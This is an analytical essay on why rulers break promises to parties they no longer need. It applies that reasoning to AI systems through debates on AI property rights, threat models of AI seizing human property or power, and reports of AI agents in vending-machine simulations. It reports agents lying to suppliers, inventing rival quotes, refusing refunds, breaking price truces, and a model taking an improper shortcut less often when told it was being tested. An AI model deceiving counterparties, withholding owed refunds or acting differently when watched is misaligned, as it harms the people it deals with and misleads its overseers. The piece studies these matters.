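The threat that every counterpart will leave stops deterring a single seizure once the ruler needs only three of them. But the ruler may still be able to seize property from those it stopped needing in earlier years, and the rest will leave whether it robs one of these or all of them. If it can rob them all, the threat fails while it still needs six counterparts. If it can also rob the counterparts it needs, the threat fails at the outset, because robbing all ten brings in 100 and costs 66.

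A ruler may still wait after the threat has failed, since it loses less by a breach each year. Barzel argues similarly that an absolute ruler repudiates his debt when the present value of what he owes is greatest, which need not be his first opportunity. The victims can't rely on the delay, though, because a sudden need for money can end it. If a war lowers δ to 0.5, the threat already fails when the ruler needs five counterparts, rather than only when it needs three. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, note that early modern wars grew increasingly expensive and put rulers' survival at risk, and that rulers have a long history of breaking their financial promises under the strain.

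Medieval kings seem to have dropped their lenders one after another. North and Weingast cite Veitch's finding that these kings mostly honored their debts, but that several large repudiations came after a second, usually more plentiful source of funds appeared. Philip IV of France confiscated the wealth of the Templars, a military order that also acted as bankers, in much the same circumstances as Edward I confiscated the wealth of the Jews.

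Individual lenders could become dispensable too. A Jewish lender in medieval England who converted to Christianity lost the right to charge interest and was no longer useful to the king, who confiscated his property. Barzel reports that Jewish lending nevertheless thrived until Henry III's reign. Lenders who did not intend to convert may have seen no threat to themselves.

### Why a known end can undo restraint from the start

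The table assumes that counterparts trust the ruler until the ruler breaks a promise. They have much less reason to trust the ruler if everyone knows when the last of them will stop being needed.

Suppose that date is the end of year ten. Selten's argument about the chain store then applies to the ruler. The ruler will cheat anyone who trusts it in year ten, so nobody will trust it then. It therefore has no reason to keep its word in year nine or, by the same logic, in any earlier year, so nobody trusts it even in year one. Game theorists call this backward induction.

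Some counterparts might keep dealing with the ruler for cash, since they risk nothing. But the ruler would keep their business even after cheating someone else, so the prospect of losing it doesn't deter the ruler from cheating others.

Barzel finds the same difficulty in Veitch's account of medieval lending. Veitch thought a king would put off repudiating his debts as long as he expected new loans to exceed his interest payments. Barzel replies that no lender can keep lending on those terms forever, so the king will eventually repudiate, and it might seem that nobody would ever lend to him. Barzel explains why people did lend by pointing to the tax on Jewish lending, which the king would lose if he repudiated.

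A ruler's restraint unravels completely only if the game played in the final year has a single equilibrium. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, points out that backward induction eliminates later rewards and punishments when the game played in each round has a unique equilibrium. Weingast's game between a ruler and two groups of subjects has more than one. If the ruler exploits both groups, it is stable for both to give in and also stable for both to resist, so they can credibly threaten to resist even in the final year. Lenders and merchants who can only stop doing business with the ruler cannot make such a threat that year.

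### How long doubt can delay the end

Backward induction also assumes that everyone is sure the ruler is calculating. As in the chain-store models, a small doubt about this keeps a calculating ruler honest until few dealings remain. That number depends on how much its counterparts are risking. Let q be the minimum chance of fair treatment a counterpart needs to trust the ruler. Applied to promises, Kreps and Wilson's rule for chain stores implies that, with n dealings left, the counterpart will trust the ruler if the chance that the ruler is faithful rather than calculating is above qⁿ.

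In the chain-store example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the ruler is faithful was enough with ten dealings left, but that assumes a q of 50%. If a counterpart would lose nine times as much from a breach as it would gain from fair treatment, q is 90% and the chance must be at least 35%. At that q, a ruler with a 10% chance of being faithful would get no trust at all unless at least 22 dealings lay ahead. Doubt about the ruler's character therefore helps counterparts most when they risk little at a time.

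When a ruler might start cheating depends on how many dealings are left rather than how many years. Kreps and Wilson show that if the same game is split into more frequent rounds for smaller stakes, the period at the end when he might cheat shrinks in proportion. A ruler who deals with people once a year might start cheating four years before the end, but if he dealt with them monthly, he would wait until the last four months.

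People in experiments behave roughly this way. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had students play a lending game eight times in a row, with a small chance that the borrower's payoffs made him prefer to repay. Borrowers without those payoffs usually repaid early on and defaulted towards the end, but they repaid more often, and later in the game, than the theory predicts. Camerer and Weigelt calculate that the theory would fit these results if lenders assumed a further 17% chance that a borrower would rather repay, perhaps because some people are simply honest. This explanation is convenient for the theory, but when other experimenters changed the borrowers' payoffs, behavior did not shift in the direction the theory predicts.

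Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, show a similar pattern. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, found that the terms of the game significantly affected how much people cooperated at first, whereas backward induction predicts no cooperation whatever the terms. Salmi notes that cooperation usually collapses near the end, and earlier among people who have played before. Counterparts who have seen other rulers stop needing anyone may therefore stop trusting their own sooner.

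Uncertainty about when the ruler will stop needing its counterparts can preserve restraint even if everyone knows the ruler is calculating. Suppose the earlier ruler, with nine useful counterparts worth 27 a year in total, has a 60% chance each year of no longer needing any of them. This risk works like impatience and lowers its δ from 0.8 to 0.32. Losing the nine would still cost it 12.7 in present value, more than the 10 it could seize. A ruler that will probably need nobody next year may therefore keep its word, even though a ruler that everybody knows will need nobody in twenty years may not.

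The ruler might learn before anyone else when a counterpart will become dispensable. Salmi studies two partners who each privately know when they will leave. The partnership ends when either does. Suppose working lowers a partner's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If their leaving dates are unrelated, both can keep working until the last period, provided each has less than about a 29% chance of leaving in any given period. A partner with two periods left still works now, because the other probably expects to stay longer and will work next period only if nobody has shirked.

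If the two dates may coincide, this simple arrangement holds only when the chance that a common event fixes both is below one third. But Salmi proves that partners can get close to full cooperation in long partnerships if they become gradually less likely to cooperate as their own exits approach, as long as there is any chance the dates are unrelated. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games when the Number of Stages is Not Commonly Known*, likewise finds that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of when the game ends is enough for cooperation.

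*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) reports an experiment in which one player was told the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower. Both players knew the game would end and knew that the other knew, but many kept cooperating. None of this protects the last party to trust the ruler. In Salmi's model, the partner who is about to leave always shirks in the final period.

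### Coalitions whose members cannot trust each other

So far, the ruler's other counterparts have been able to respond only by withdrawing their business. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*, consider people who share power and can expel one another. Any group with more than half of the members' combined power can permanently expel the rest. Members cannot make binding promises about the future. Each wants above all to be in the final ruling group, and then to hold as large a share of its power as possible.

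A group of two does not last. If their powers are 12 and 11, the stronger has more than half and expels the weaker.

If three members have powers of 12, 11 and 10, any two can expel the third. But the stronger of those two would then expel the weaker. The member with 11 therefore refuses to side with the member with 12, and the member with 10 refuses to side with either, so all three stay. This holds even if all three are entirely selfish and there is no outside authority.

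If a fourth member with a power of 13 joins, the members with 10, 11 and 12 together have 33 of the total 46. They know that a group of three is stable, so they can expel the newcomer without fear. They also prefer to expel the strongest member, since that leaves each of them with the largest share. The member with 10, for example, goes from 22% of the group's power to 30%.

Groups of five and six also shrink to three, because some set of three members holds a majority of the power. In a group of seven with nearly equal power, three members are too few for a majority. Four could expel the other three, but one of the four would be expelled afterwards, so that member refuses to take part. The stable sizes are therefore 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, where each size is twice the previous one plus one. Power must be nearly but not exactly equal, because if two members had exactly the same power, neither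 could expel the other.

Requiring a larger majority does not always make members safer. If expelling anyone takes more than 70% of the group's power, a group of five becomes stable, because the four members needed to expel the fifth would then shrink to three. But a group of seven, which is stable under simple majority rule, becomes unstable, because five members can expel the other two and remain a stable group.

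Power is rarely this equal. Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus took joint control of Rome in 43 BC, but Octavian forced Lepidus out in 36 BC and defeated Antony five years later. According to the theory, Antony should have protected Lepidus, but he was campaigning in the East, and Lepidus's own troops had deserted to Octavian. Plutarch reports that Antony later complained about Lepidus's removal, partly because Octavian had kept Lepidus's army and territory for himself.

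### Fear of being next

The member with 10 defends a colleague without learning anything new about anyone's character, since each of the three already knew from the start that the others would expel them if they stood to gain. An expulsion frightens the remaining members because it changes who can outvote whom.

A member's death from illness would frighten the others just as much. If one of a group of seven dies, three of the remaining six can expel the other three, so each survivor has about an even chance of being expelled. People who judge a ruler only by character would not react to the death, because it is not evidence about anyone's honesty. They would react to the expulsion of the fourth member in the earlier example, even though the three who remain have nothing to fear from each other. Bystanders who fear being next also have a reason to save the victim, whereas those who only judge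 the ruler's character can wait until the breach has happened and then leave.

This fear protects a party only if that party helps to protect the others. Suppose the fourth member has a power of 0.1 instead of 13. The other three are just as safe after expelling it, so none of them has a reason to object. A lender whom the king no longer needs may still be safe if it has soldiers, votes or money that the king's other lenders would want on their side in a later quarrel. If it has nothing to offer them, its safety depends on what they infer from how the king treats it. If the ruler has more power than everyone else combined, no alliance among the others can protect any of them.

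The early Stuart kings of England gave many people reason to think they might be next. According to North and Weingast, James I and Charles I sold monopolies, preferably in profitable trades whose members did not support the king. Both also forced subjects to lend them money, and they took eleven years to repay one loan from 1617. James sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London. Two years later Charles was at war with Parliament. North and Weingast stress that religion also divided the country, so it is hard to say how much of the opposition came from fear for property. Many of Charles's opponents had also already been injured themselves.

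### Those whom the ruler will need longest

The people the ruler will soon stop needing have the most to fear from an early breach, but the ruler loses little if they leave. Suppose a first breach convinces the nine useful counterparts that the ruler will seize 10 from each of them as soon as it stops needing that counterpart. They know the order in which they will become dispensable, and they discount the future at the same rate as the ruler.

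| Years until the ruler stops needing the counterpart | Present value of the 10 it expects to lose | What the ruler loses if it leaves now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 10.0 |

If leaving costs each counterpart 5 in lost business, only the three nearest to being dropped will leave. The ruler then loses 6.7, which is less than it gained from the breach. If leaving costs 4, the fourth leaves too, and the ruler loses 12.6, which would have deterred the breach.

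A counterpart that expects to be useful for nine years could stay for eight and then withdraw its property. But if all the counterparts plan to leave a year early, the ruler has less future business to lose and more reason to seize their property before they go. They would then have to leave even earlier, and trust unravels from the end as before.

Edward I dropped the Ricciardi, his Italian bankers, although they had good reason to expect to serve him for a long time. From 1275, according to VoxEU, they collected his new customs duty on exports of wool and hides, worth around £10,000 a year, so they collected part of what he owed them themselves.

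If nobody knows the order in which the ruler will drop its counterparts, each of the nine expects to lose the same amount, about 3.8 in present value. If leaving costs 4, none of them leaves and the first victim has no protection. If leaving costs 3.5, they all leave and the ruler loses 56. Not knowing the order can therefore protect the first victim or leave it exposed, depending on a small difference in the others' cost of leaving.

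The ruler also may not know whom it will need. A banker who is useless in peacetime might be worth 30 in a year of war. If war comes one year in ten, the banker is worth 3 a year on average, or 12 today, and the ruler will not seize 10 from him even if nobody else would react. But if another banker could provide the same money in wartime, the ruler could rob this one without losing anything. And once a war has started and lowered the ruler's δ to 0.5, even an irreplaceable banker's help in future wars is worth only 3, less than the 10 the ruler could seize.

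## Whether AI systems would keep commitments to people they no longer need

Every ruler described so far depended on other people. Edward I could do without Jewish lenders because Italian lenders were willing to replace them, but an AI system might eventually not need people at all. Leading developers are trying to build systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and pursue long-term goals without supervision. If such systems owned property or ran companies and governments, people might be unable to make them keep their promises.

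If AI systems no longer needed a particular person, that person's safety would depend on whom the systems still needed. In the inequality g ≤ γ(v + s·V), the person's own value, v, is zero in each of three possible situations, which differ in V. The systems might be able to do without any particular person but not without people in general, much as a medieval city could spare any one merchant. V would then include other people, who might take warning from a breach, or a court or a union might get them to respond together. Later, the systems might have no use for people but still depend on each other. A breach would then hurt the system responsible only if the others distrusted it or feared for their own property. Or a single system might be able to do everything itself, in which case V would be zero and nobody's reaction would matter.

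### While people in general are still useful

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law currently pushes people and AI systems towards conflict. An AI system is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by only 40%, the developer gains by switching it off and building one whose goals overlap by 80%. A system that expects this has a reason to escape or resist, which gives people even more reason to disable it. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best choice is to attack.

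Their remedy is to let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. Courts could then enforce ordinary deals between humans and AI systems, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But each ordinary deal benefits both sides and makes further deals possible, so whichever side starts a war gives up all the later ones.

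Suppose people and AI systems share wealth of 100 equally, and a war would destroy 20 of it and leave the rest to the winner. If each side has an even chance of winning, war is worth 40 to each, less than the 50 it already has. If each side also gains 5 a year from trade, peace is worth 70 to each at a discount factor (δ) of 0.8. But AI systems with a 90% chance of winning would expect 72 from war, so they would attack. Trade can therefore keep the peace with a stronger party, but it has to be worth more as that party gets stronger.

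The model treats people as one player and AI systems as another, so it does not explain why a system would honor a contract with someone whose work it will never want. That reason has to come from the courts, which can enforce a contract whether or not the claimant is useful to the other side. A system that defied a judgment would put its other contracts at risk. Guilds gave their least important members similar protection, but the courts' protection covers everyone with a valid claim.

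In the podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, host Daniel Filan asked whether reputation could serve the same purpose. Lawsuits often cost more than they recover, and companies treat customers well partly because a cheated customer can complain in public. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot, but he thinks it builds on law. He cited *Order Without Law*, in which the legal scholar Robert Ellickson describes neighbors who settle disputes informally. Salib thinks such arrangements mostly suit small, close-knit communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Apple could hardly do business if others could empty its bank account and it had no right to complain, as is true of AI systems today.

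Medieval trade suggests that how far news travels may matter more than the size of the community. In Greif's model, a city that lost ten merchants for each one it cheated would stay honest even when trade was close to its ideal volume. AI systems and their customers could exchange complaints much faster than medieval merchants did. But the merchants in that example all believed the complaints they heard, whereas a person complaining about an AI system would have to persuade strangers without a court's help.

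None of this lasts unless people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people might, even if AI systems become better at everything. Salib gives the example of a tax lawyer who bills $2,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She should still pay an accountant $300 to do it more slowly, because she could bill $1,000 in that half-hour. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI system short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for work it values more.

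The argument would fail if the system were short of energy. People need energy to live, and the system could do their work with less, so Salib and Goldstein expect that it would rather take over the power supply and let people starve. Filan added, and Salib agreed, that people could have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on, and that a very advanced system might find it too much trouble to explain a task to a human worker.

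Salib also accepts that if both sides can foresee when trade will stop being worthwhile, and expect a war then, backward induction again gives them a reason to fight now. Uncertainty about the date also reduces that incentive, which led Filan to suggest that people should study how long trade will last but not tell the AI systems what they find.

### Hanson's case for people with nothing to sell

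The economist Robin Hanson, in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, argued in 2009 that people could be safe even if AI systems had no more use for them than the young have for retirees. A majority could rob or kill almost any small group today, yet majorities rarely do. In an example from his 1994 essay on human minds copied into computers, short people don't murder all the tall people one night, partly because blond people might be next. Applied to AI systems, the argument has four steps:

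1. AI systems will differ in their goals and power, so they will need law to trade and keep the peace among themselves.
2. If people live under the same law, most of the powerful systems would have to agree to set it aside before they could take people's property.
3. Once they had done so, everyone would know that rights give way to power. A second seizure would be easier to organize, and each system would have more reason to fear being its victim.
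4. That added danger would cost the systems more than people's property is worth, so they would leave it alone.

Hanson adds that it is harder to rob a group that mixes with everyone else. Its members would hear early of any plan to rob them, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest other victims. He therefore wants people and AI systems to use the same legal institutions. He assumes that AI systems will become powerful gradually and peacefully.

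Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* later applied the same reasoning to contracts. Older generations could save for retirement and pay younger ones, including AI systems, to preserve particular loyalties. Their descendants would hesitate to break these contracts for fear that other contracts would break down too.

The fourth step depends on how much people own. Suppose people own 5% of all property, and the AI systems take it and divide it among themselves in proportion to what each already has. Each becomes about 5% richer. A system gains from this only if the seizure adds less than a 5% chance that it will lose everything in a later one. If people owned half of all property, that chance would have to be below 50%. The break-even risk equals people's share of property, leaving aside the cost of the seizure and any damage to the economy.

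Hanson's argument is strongest when people own little and weakest if AI systems stop needing people while people still own nearly everything. Letting AI systems earn and save money would then protect people, because people would own a smaller share of wealth and AI systems would gain less by robbing them.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi applies Hanson's argument to a world in which people live entirely off their investments. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. His main example is Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories and industrial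 output fell by 80%.

These examples are less reassuring than they look. The Bolsheviks took property from the people who were running the farms and factories, in the middle of a civil war, whereas seizing the savings of people who produce nothing need not reduce output. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, makes a similar objection about Alaska. Alaskans resemble other Americans and do useful work, so what happened to them could happen to anyone, but AI systems could distinguish people who still produce something from people who don't.

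Assadi replied that most AI systems will end up on the wrong side of that line. If newer systems keep replacing older ones, today's productive system will one day be useless and living off its savings, like the people it helped to rob. It would not want to set a precedent that the useless may lose their property. Repeated replacement therefore helps protect those dropped first, because those who expect to be dropped later have a reason to defend them.

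Their objections may not count for much, though. In the earlier example of nine counterparts who became dispensable one by one, those with the most reason to leave were the ones the ruler needed least. Filan imagined a top group of AI systems that do 60% of all work and will never become obsolete. Assadi thought the other systems might refuse to work for the same wages after a seizure. Filan answered that the top systems could then take the others' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi replied that the weaker systems might destroy their computers first, and that small, cheap systems would still be the best choice for simple jobs, so the top systems would just have to build more small systems.

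Some system might also take the risk anyway. Filan suggested that each AI system might have a 0.5% chance of attempting a seizure, and that one successful seizure would leave the rest with less reason to hold back. If 200 systems each decided independently, the chance that at least one would try is 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought the other systems might stop such an attempt in order to protect the property system.

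### Barnett on systems that are still weak

Matthew Barnett makes a related case in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), mainly for AI systems too weak to take over the world. Rights would let a system openly pursue goals that differ from its owner's, instead of having to hide them or risk being altered. In Barnett's example, a system of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips would probably get more of them by earning money and buying them than by stealing, because theft could get it shut down.

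A commenter objected that an AI system would still look for profitable crimes it could hide. In the commenter's example, a system could double its wealth by starting a pandemic that killed some of the people it worked with, but would have a 40% chance of being caught. If being caught meant losing everything, the crime would still raise its expected wealth by 20%. Barnett pointed to the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational parties usually prefer a bargain to a costly fight. But the system cannot bargain over a secret crime without revealing it, and the commenter noted that such a bargain would be extortion. The same problem limits Hanson's argument, since other AI systems cannot punish or learn from a breach they cannot trace.

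### Whether the restraint depends on being human

One early reader of Hanson asked which of the forces that keep majorities lawful today would still work among AI systems. Two do not seem specific to humans. Anyone who plots to rob a minority must recruit a majority, and any recruit might report the plot. A successful robbery also makes the next one easier, which should worry anyone who might be the next victim. But people also feel compassion and tend to conform, and AI systems might do neither. The safety of retirees is therefore weak evidence about how AI systems would behave, because most people would not want to rob retirees even if they could get away with it.

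Groups that the majority dislikes are a better test, and medieval England is a discouraging example. Italian bankers kept lending to the crown while it ruined the Jewish lenders, and the crown later ruined the Italians too.

AI systems may think further ahead than medieval bankers did, and they would know from the start that newer systems could replace them. The number of independent systems also matters, because three that together were as powerful as everyone else could plot a seizure much more easily than millions could. But a simple count may be misleading, since copies with the same goals may act as a single decision-maker, as Salib and Goldstein point out. Millions of copies of a few models might therefore be no harder to organize than a few individuals.

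### People as a separate class

Hanson's argument also fails if AI systems think that robbing people is not evidence of how they treat each other. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this objection. You would not think a man a thief because he took eggs from a hen in his barn. AI systems could likewise respect each other's property but not people's, and none of them would feel less secure. This objection applies the view that each counterpart judges only its own case to an especially clear class boundary, the one between AI systems and people.

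Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. It is easy to predict that the human residents would take control, even though nobody can say exactly how. The city is more like the situation in which people own 95% of everything than one in which they own a small share. When people own 95%, the gain from seizing their property would outweigh almost any fear of being next.

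Assadi has several replies. He thinks people rob hens because hens cannot take part in a system of property, not because they are stupid. He cites Katja Grace's argument that people would trade with ants, perhaps paying them to clean pipes, if ants could understand an offer. Amazon is far better organized than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but they share a legal system and Amazon leaves him alone. If many kinds of AI system worked with people in the same companies, the boundary between AI systems and people would also be harder to see. Denying rights to all AI systems would sharpen that boundary by giving them a common grievance.

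Filan objected that pigs understand something like "don't kill me", and people kill them anyway, without worrying that AI systems might someday treat people the same way. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about that possibility, whereas AI systems will certainly think about their successors. But Filan's impression was that people working on the risks from AI, who think about the possibility most, mostly still eat meat.

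Assadi's own historical example partly supports the objection. The US government under Thomas Jefferson encouraged the Cherokees to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. Andrew Jackson's government later broke its treaties with them and took their remaining land. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because tribes further west stopped trusting American promises and fought harder. This spillover reached other tribes but not white landowners, who had no reason to think the government would take their farms next.

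Assadi describes the colonization of Tasmania as the clearest case in which total dispossession may have benefited the colonizers. The Tasmanians had far less technology than the British and no authorities the British could negotiate with, and the two sides had never shared a legal system. People and AI systems would share a legal system from the start if AI systems gained property rights early. But the gap in ability could eventually become just as wide, and Assadi relies on a long shared history to make up for it.

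### If AI systems can inspect each other

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have better ways than reputation to judge each other. Two systems might examine each other's internal workings, redesign themselves so that others can verify their honesty, or jointly build a third system that both trust. People probably lack the skill to take part in such deals or to spot a fraudulent one.

Even an imperfect inspection could replace much of the information that a breach provides. In the earlier Bayes example, a ruler was only 29% likely to be trustworthy after a breach. Suppose the same is true of an AI system that has robbed people, and that every trustworthy system passes an inspection but only 1% of untrustworthy ones do. If the system passes, it is 98% likely to be trustworthy, so other systems can safely go on dealing with it. If 20% of untrustworthy systems pass, that probability is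 only 67%, and the system's record still matters.

Assadi doubts that inspection will work so well. Neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems, are opaque even to themselves, and one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built enforcer. A weaker AI system might be no better than a person at finding it. He argues that robbing people will remain risky for AI systems as long as they have to predict each other's behavior partly from past conduct.

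Inspection also does not settle what happens when power shifts. In the stable ruling group of three described earlier, each member already knew that the others were selfish, so confirming it would not reassure anyone. Binding promises would reassure them, and if AI systems could use inspection to make such promises, they could agree to rob people and stop there. The main obstacle to that agreement is future systems, which today's systems cannot inspect or bind because they have not been built yet.

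### When an AI system needs nobody

If one system can defend itself, do all its own work and build its own replacements, both v and V are zero. It would keep a promise only if it cared about doing so or gained nothing by breaking it. Assadi accepts that property rights would not protect people against such a system. Salib conceded the same to Filan about an arbitrarily powerful AI with nothing to fear from people, because without a risk of losing there is no prisoner's dilemma for rights to solve. According to the law review article, "We are dead either way" if systems are this powerful, whether or not people grant them rights.

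Salib and Goldstein therefore limit their case to what they call moderately powerful systems, which could harm people badly but would risk a lot by trying. They think this range is wide. A system would become too powerful for it only if it could win quickly and with little loss, before people could destroy the resources it wanted, and had nothing to gain from trade.

A moderately powerful AI system might keep its promises only until it had used its rights to become powerful enough to need nobody. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI systems should keep their rights only if they don't use their wealth to become more dangerous. This condition has to work while a system still needs people, because after that the threat of losing its right to sue would not deter it.

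How likely this is depends mainly on how quickly one system could pull ahead of the rest. In early 2026 Assadi put the chance that AI systems improving their own software would cause an explosion in AI ability at 5–10%. He told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement was also roughly 5–10% if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These are personal guesses. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single dominant AI is quite plausible. They add that several systems might merge or build a common successor, so people could lose the protection of competing AI systems even if no single system pulled ahead.

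### Promises to AI models

Developers may also make promises to AI models. Here the developer is the ruler, and a model about to be replaced is the party no longer needed. Salib and Goldstein doubt that people can credibly promise even not to shut a model down arbitrarily, since a capable model would expect them to withdraw the promise once doing so benefited them. The law doesn't help either, since, as Salib notes, a company that emptied its model's digital wallet would legally be taking its own money. A record of kept promises might partly make up for this. Later models train on internet text, which could include accounts of how the developer treated earlier models, and they have good reason to put themselves in the same class as a model the developer has replaced. But developers choose what their models read and can retrain one that distrusts them, so they have more control over this reputation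 than kings had over theirs. A model that knew this would have less reason to trust a clean record.

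## How present AI systems treat many counterparts, and who finds out

No AI system is yet strong enough to ignore the courts, but companies already let AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without supervision) buy, sell and negotiate for them. Simulated businesses provide some of the most detailed evidence on how these agents treat the parties they deal with.

### A shop whose customers cannot warn each other

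Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has AI models run an imaginary vending machine. In the first version of the test, which Petersson (2025) described in *Vending-Bench*, every model sometimes lost track of the business, forgetting orders or misreading delivery dates. In the harder *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs the business for one simulated year. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, reliable ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds at any time. Andon Labs tells the model that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

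Sales depend on factors such as price, weather and the day of the week. Andon Labs does not mention the machine's refund record among them, so refusing one customer a refund apparently cannot deter others. In the inequality g ≤ γ(v + s·V), s is then about zero, and v is tiny for a single customer. The year also ends on a known date, after which suppliers are worth nothing to the model.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported six runs for each of three new models. Its table also includes two earlier models.

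| Model | Average final balance | Conduct towards suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival suppliers' quotes, ignored most refund requests |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
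| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79, presented the results as its old supplier's prices, and described three weeks of business as months.

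An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, came closer to breaking a commitment. According to the website Claude World, it won a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought exclusively from them and ordered more than 500 units a month. It had been buying from competitors, and it placed only one more order. In its end-of-year review, it listed not paying refunds as a success because this had saved hundreds of dollars.

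Opus 5 mostly ignored refund requests too. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it paid out $8.54 over six games against other models, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. A calculating ruler treats a counterpart it can do without in the same way. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same lack of penalties and paid about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance, which the Japanese site TechFeed puts at roughly $7,400.

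The simulation seems to have no reputation spillovers, so fear of them probably didn't make GPT-5.6 Sol pay or keep GPT-6 Astra honest. Their training is a likelier explanation. Without spillovers, the other models' lies and unpaid refunds also don't show what those models would do if customers could tell each other how they were treated.

Financial trouble may also matter. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. Pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, and some of their choices were harmful. Kings at war broke their financial promises under similar pressure.

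### Truces between machines

In the competitive version of the test, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. The Ukrainian report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes the July 2026 games. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had information that their rivals were AI models, but could not identify which ones because each appeared under a human name.

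GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It sent an angry email but said it considered the trick competitive rather than fraudulent and would not report it to the management. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the management and demanded a fine or disqualification. The management sent the same automatic reply to every message and never took any action.

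Over all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These were mostly agreements to keep prices up, so customers gained when they failed, and breaking one is a poor measure of bad character. The games are also a poor test of spillovers, because a machine that undercuts an agreed price takes sales from every rival on the street, leaving no uninjured party to observe the breach.

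### Games between strangers

The donation game adds the missing bystander. One player, the donor, can give up an amount c to give another player a larger benefit b. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that the game is appealing because it isolates how a third party revises a donor's reputation after seeing a single act. In the version that *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses for AI agents, the recipient can never repay the donor, so v is zero by design. A selfish agent should give only if others will hear about it and treat the agent accordingly, so the game lets agents gossip in public.

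Suppose giving takes 1 point from the donor and adds 3 to the recipient, and points in the next round are weighted by δ = 0.8. An agent that refuses to give is refused help in the next round with probability p, and is then forgiven. Refusing saves it 1 point now and loses it an expected 0.8 × 3 × p, or 2.4p, so a selfish agent does better by giving only if p is at least about 42%. With no public record, p is zero and the selfish agent never gives. With a complete record, p depends on how often the next donor holds the refusal against it. If donors overlook 60% of refusals, p is 40% and the selfish agent still does better by refusing.

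*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) extends the theory to groups and finds that cooperation lasts only under a strict rule, "all good, help; one bad, halt". Language models asked to judge reputations tended to be too forgiving, which can make them unreliable at preventing exploitation in the long run. The strict rule also helps dispensable parties, because a whole group loses help if one member has a bad name, and the others therefore have a reason to keep such members out.

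So in theory, visibility should change how a selfish agent treats a stranger it will never meet again. There is some direct evidence that being watched affects current models, though the watcher was a tester. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting, improper shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The shortcut also harmed no stranger, so a model that behaves better for a tester might still treat a customer no better when other customers could hear about it.

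### Whose reputation would suffer

Everyone knew whose reputation was at stake when Edward I seized a banker's assets, but this is less clear when an AI agent cheats a supplier. The supplier might distrust that running copy, every copy of the same model version, everything its developer makes, or AI systems in general. It might also blame the company that gave the agent its instructions.

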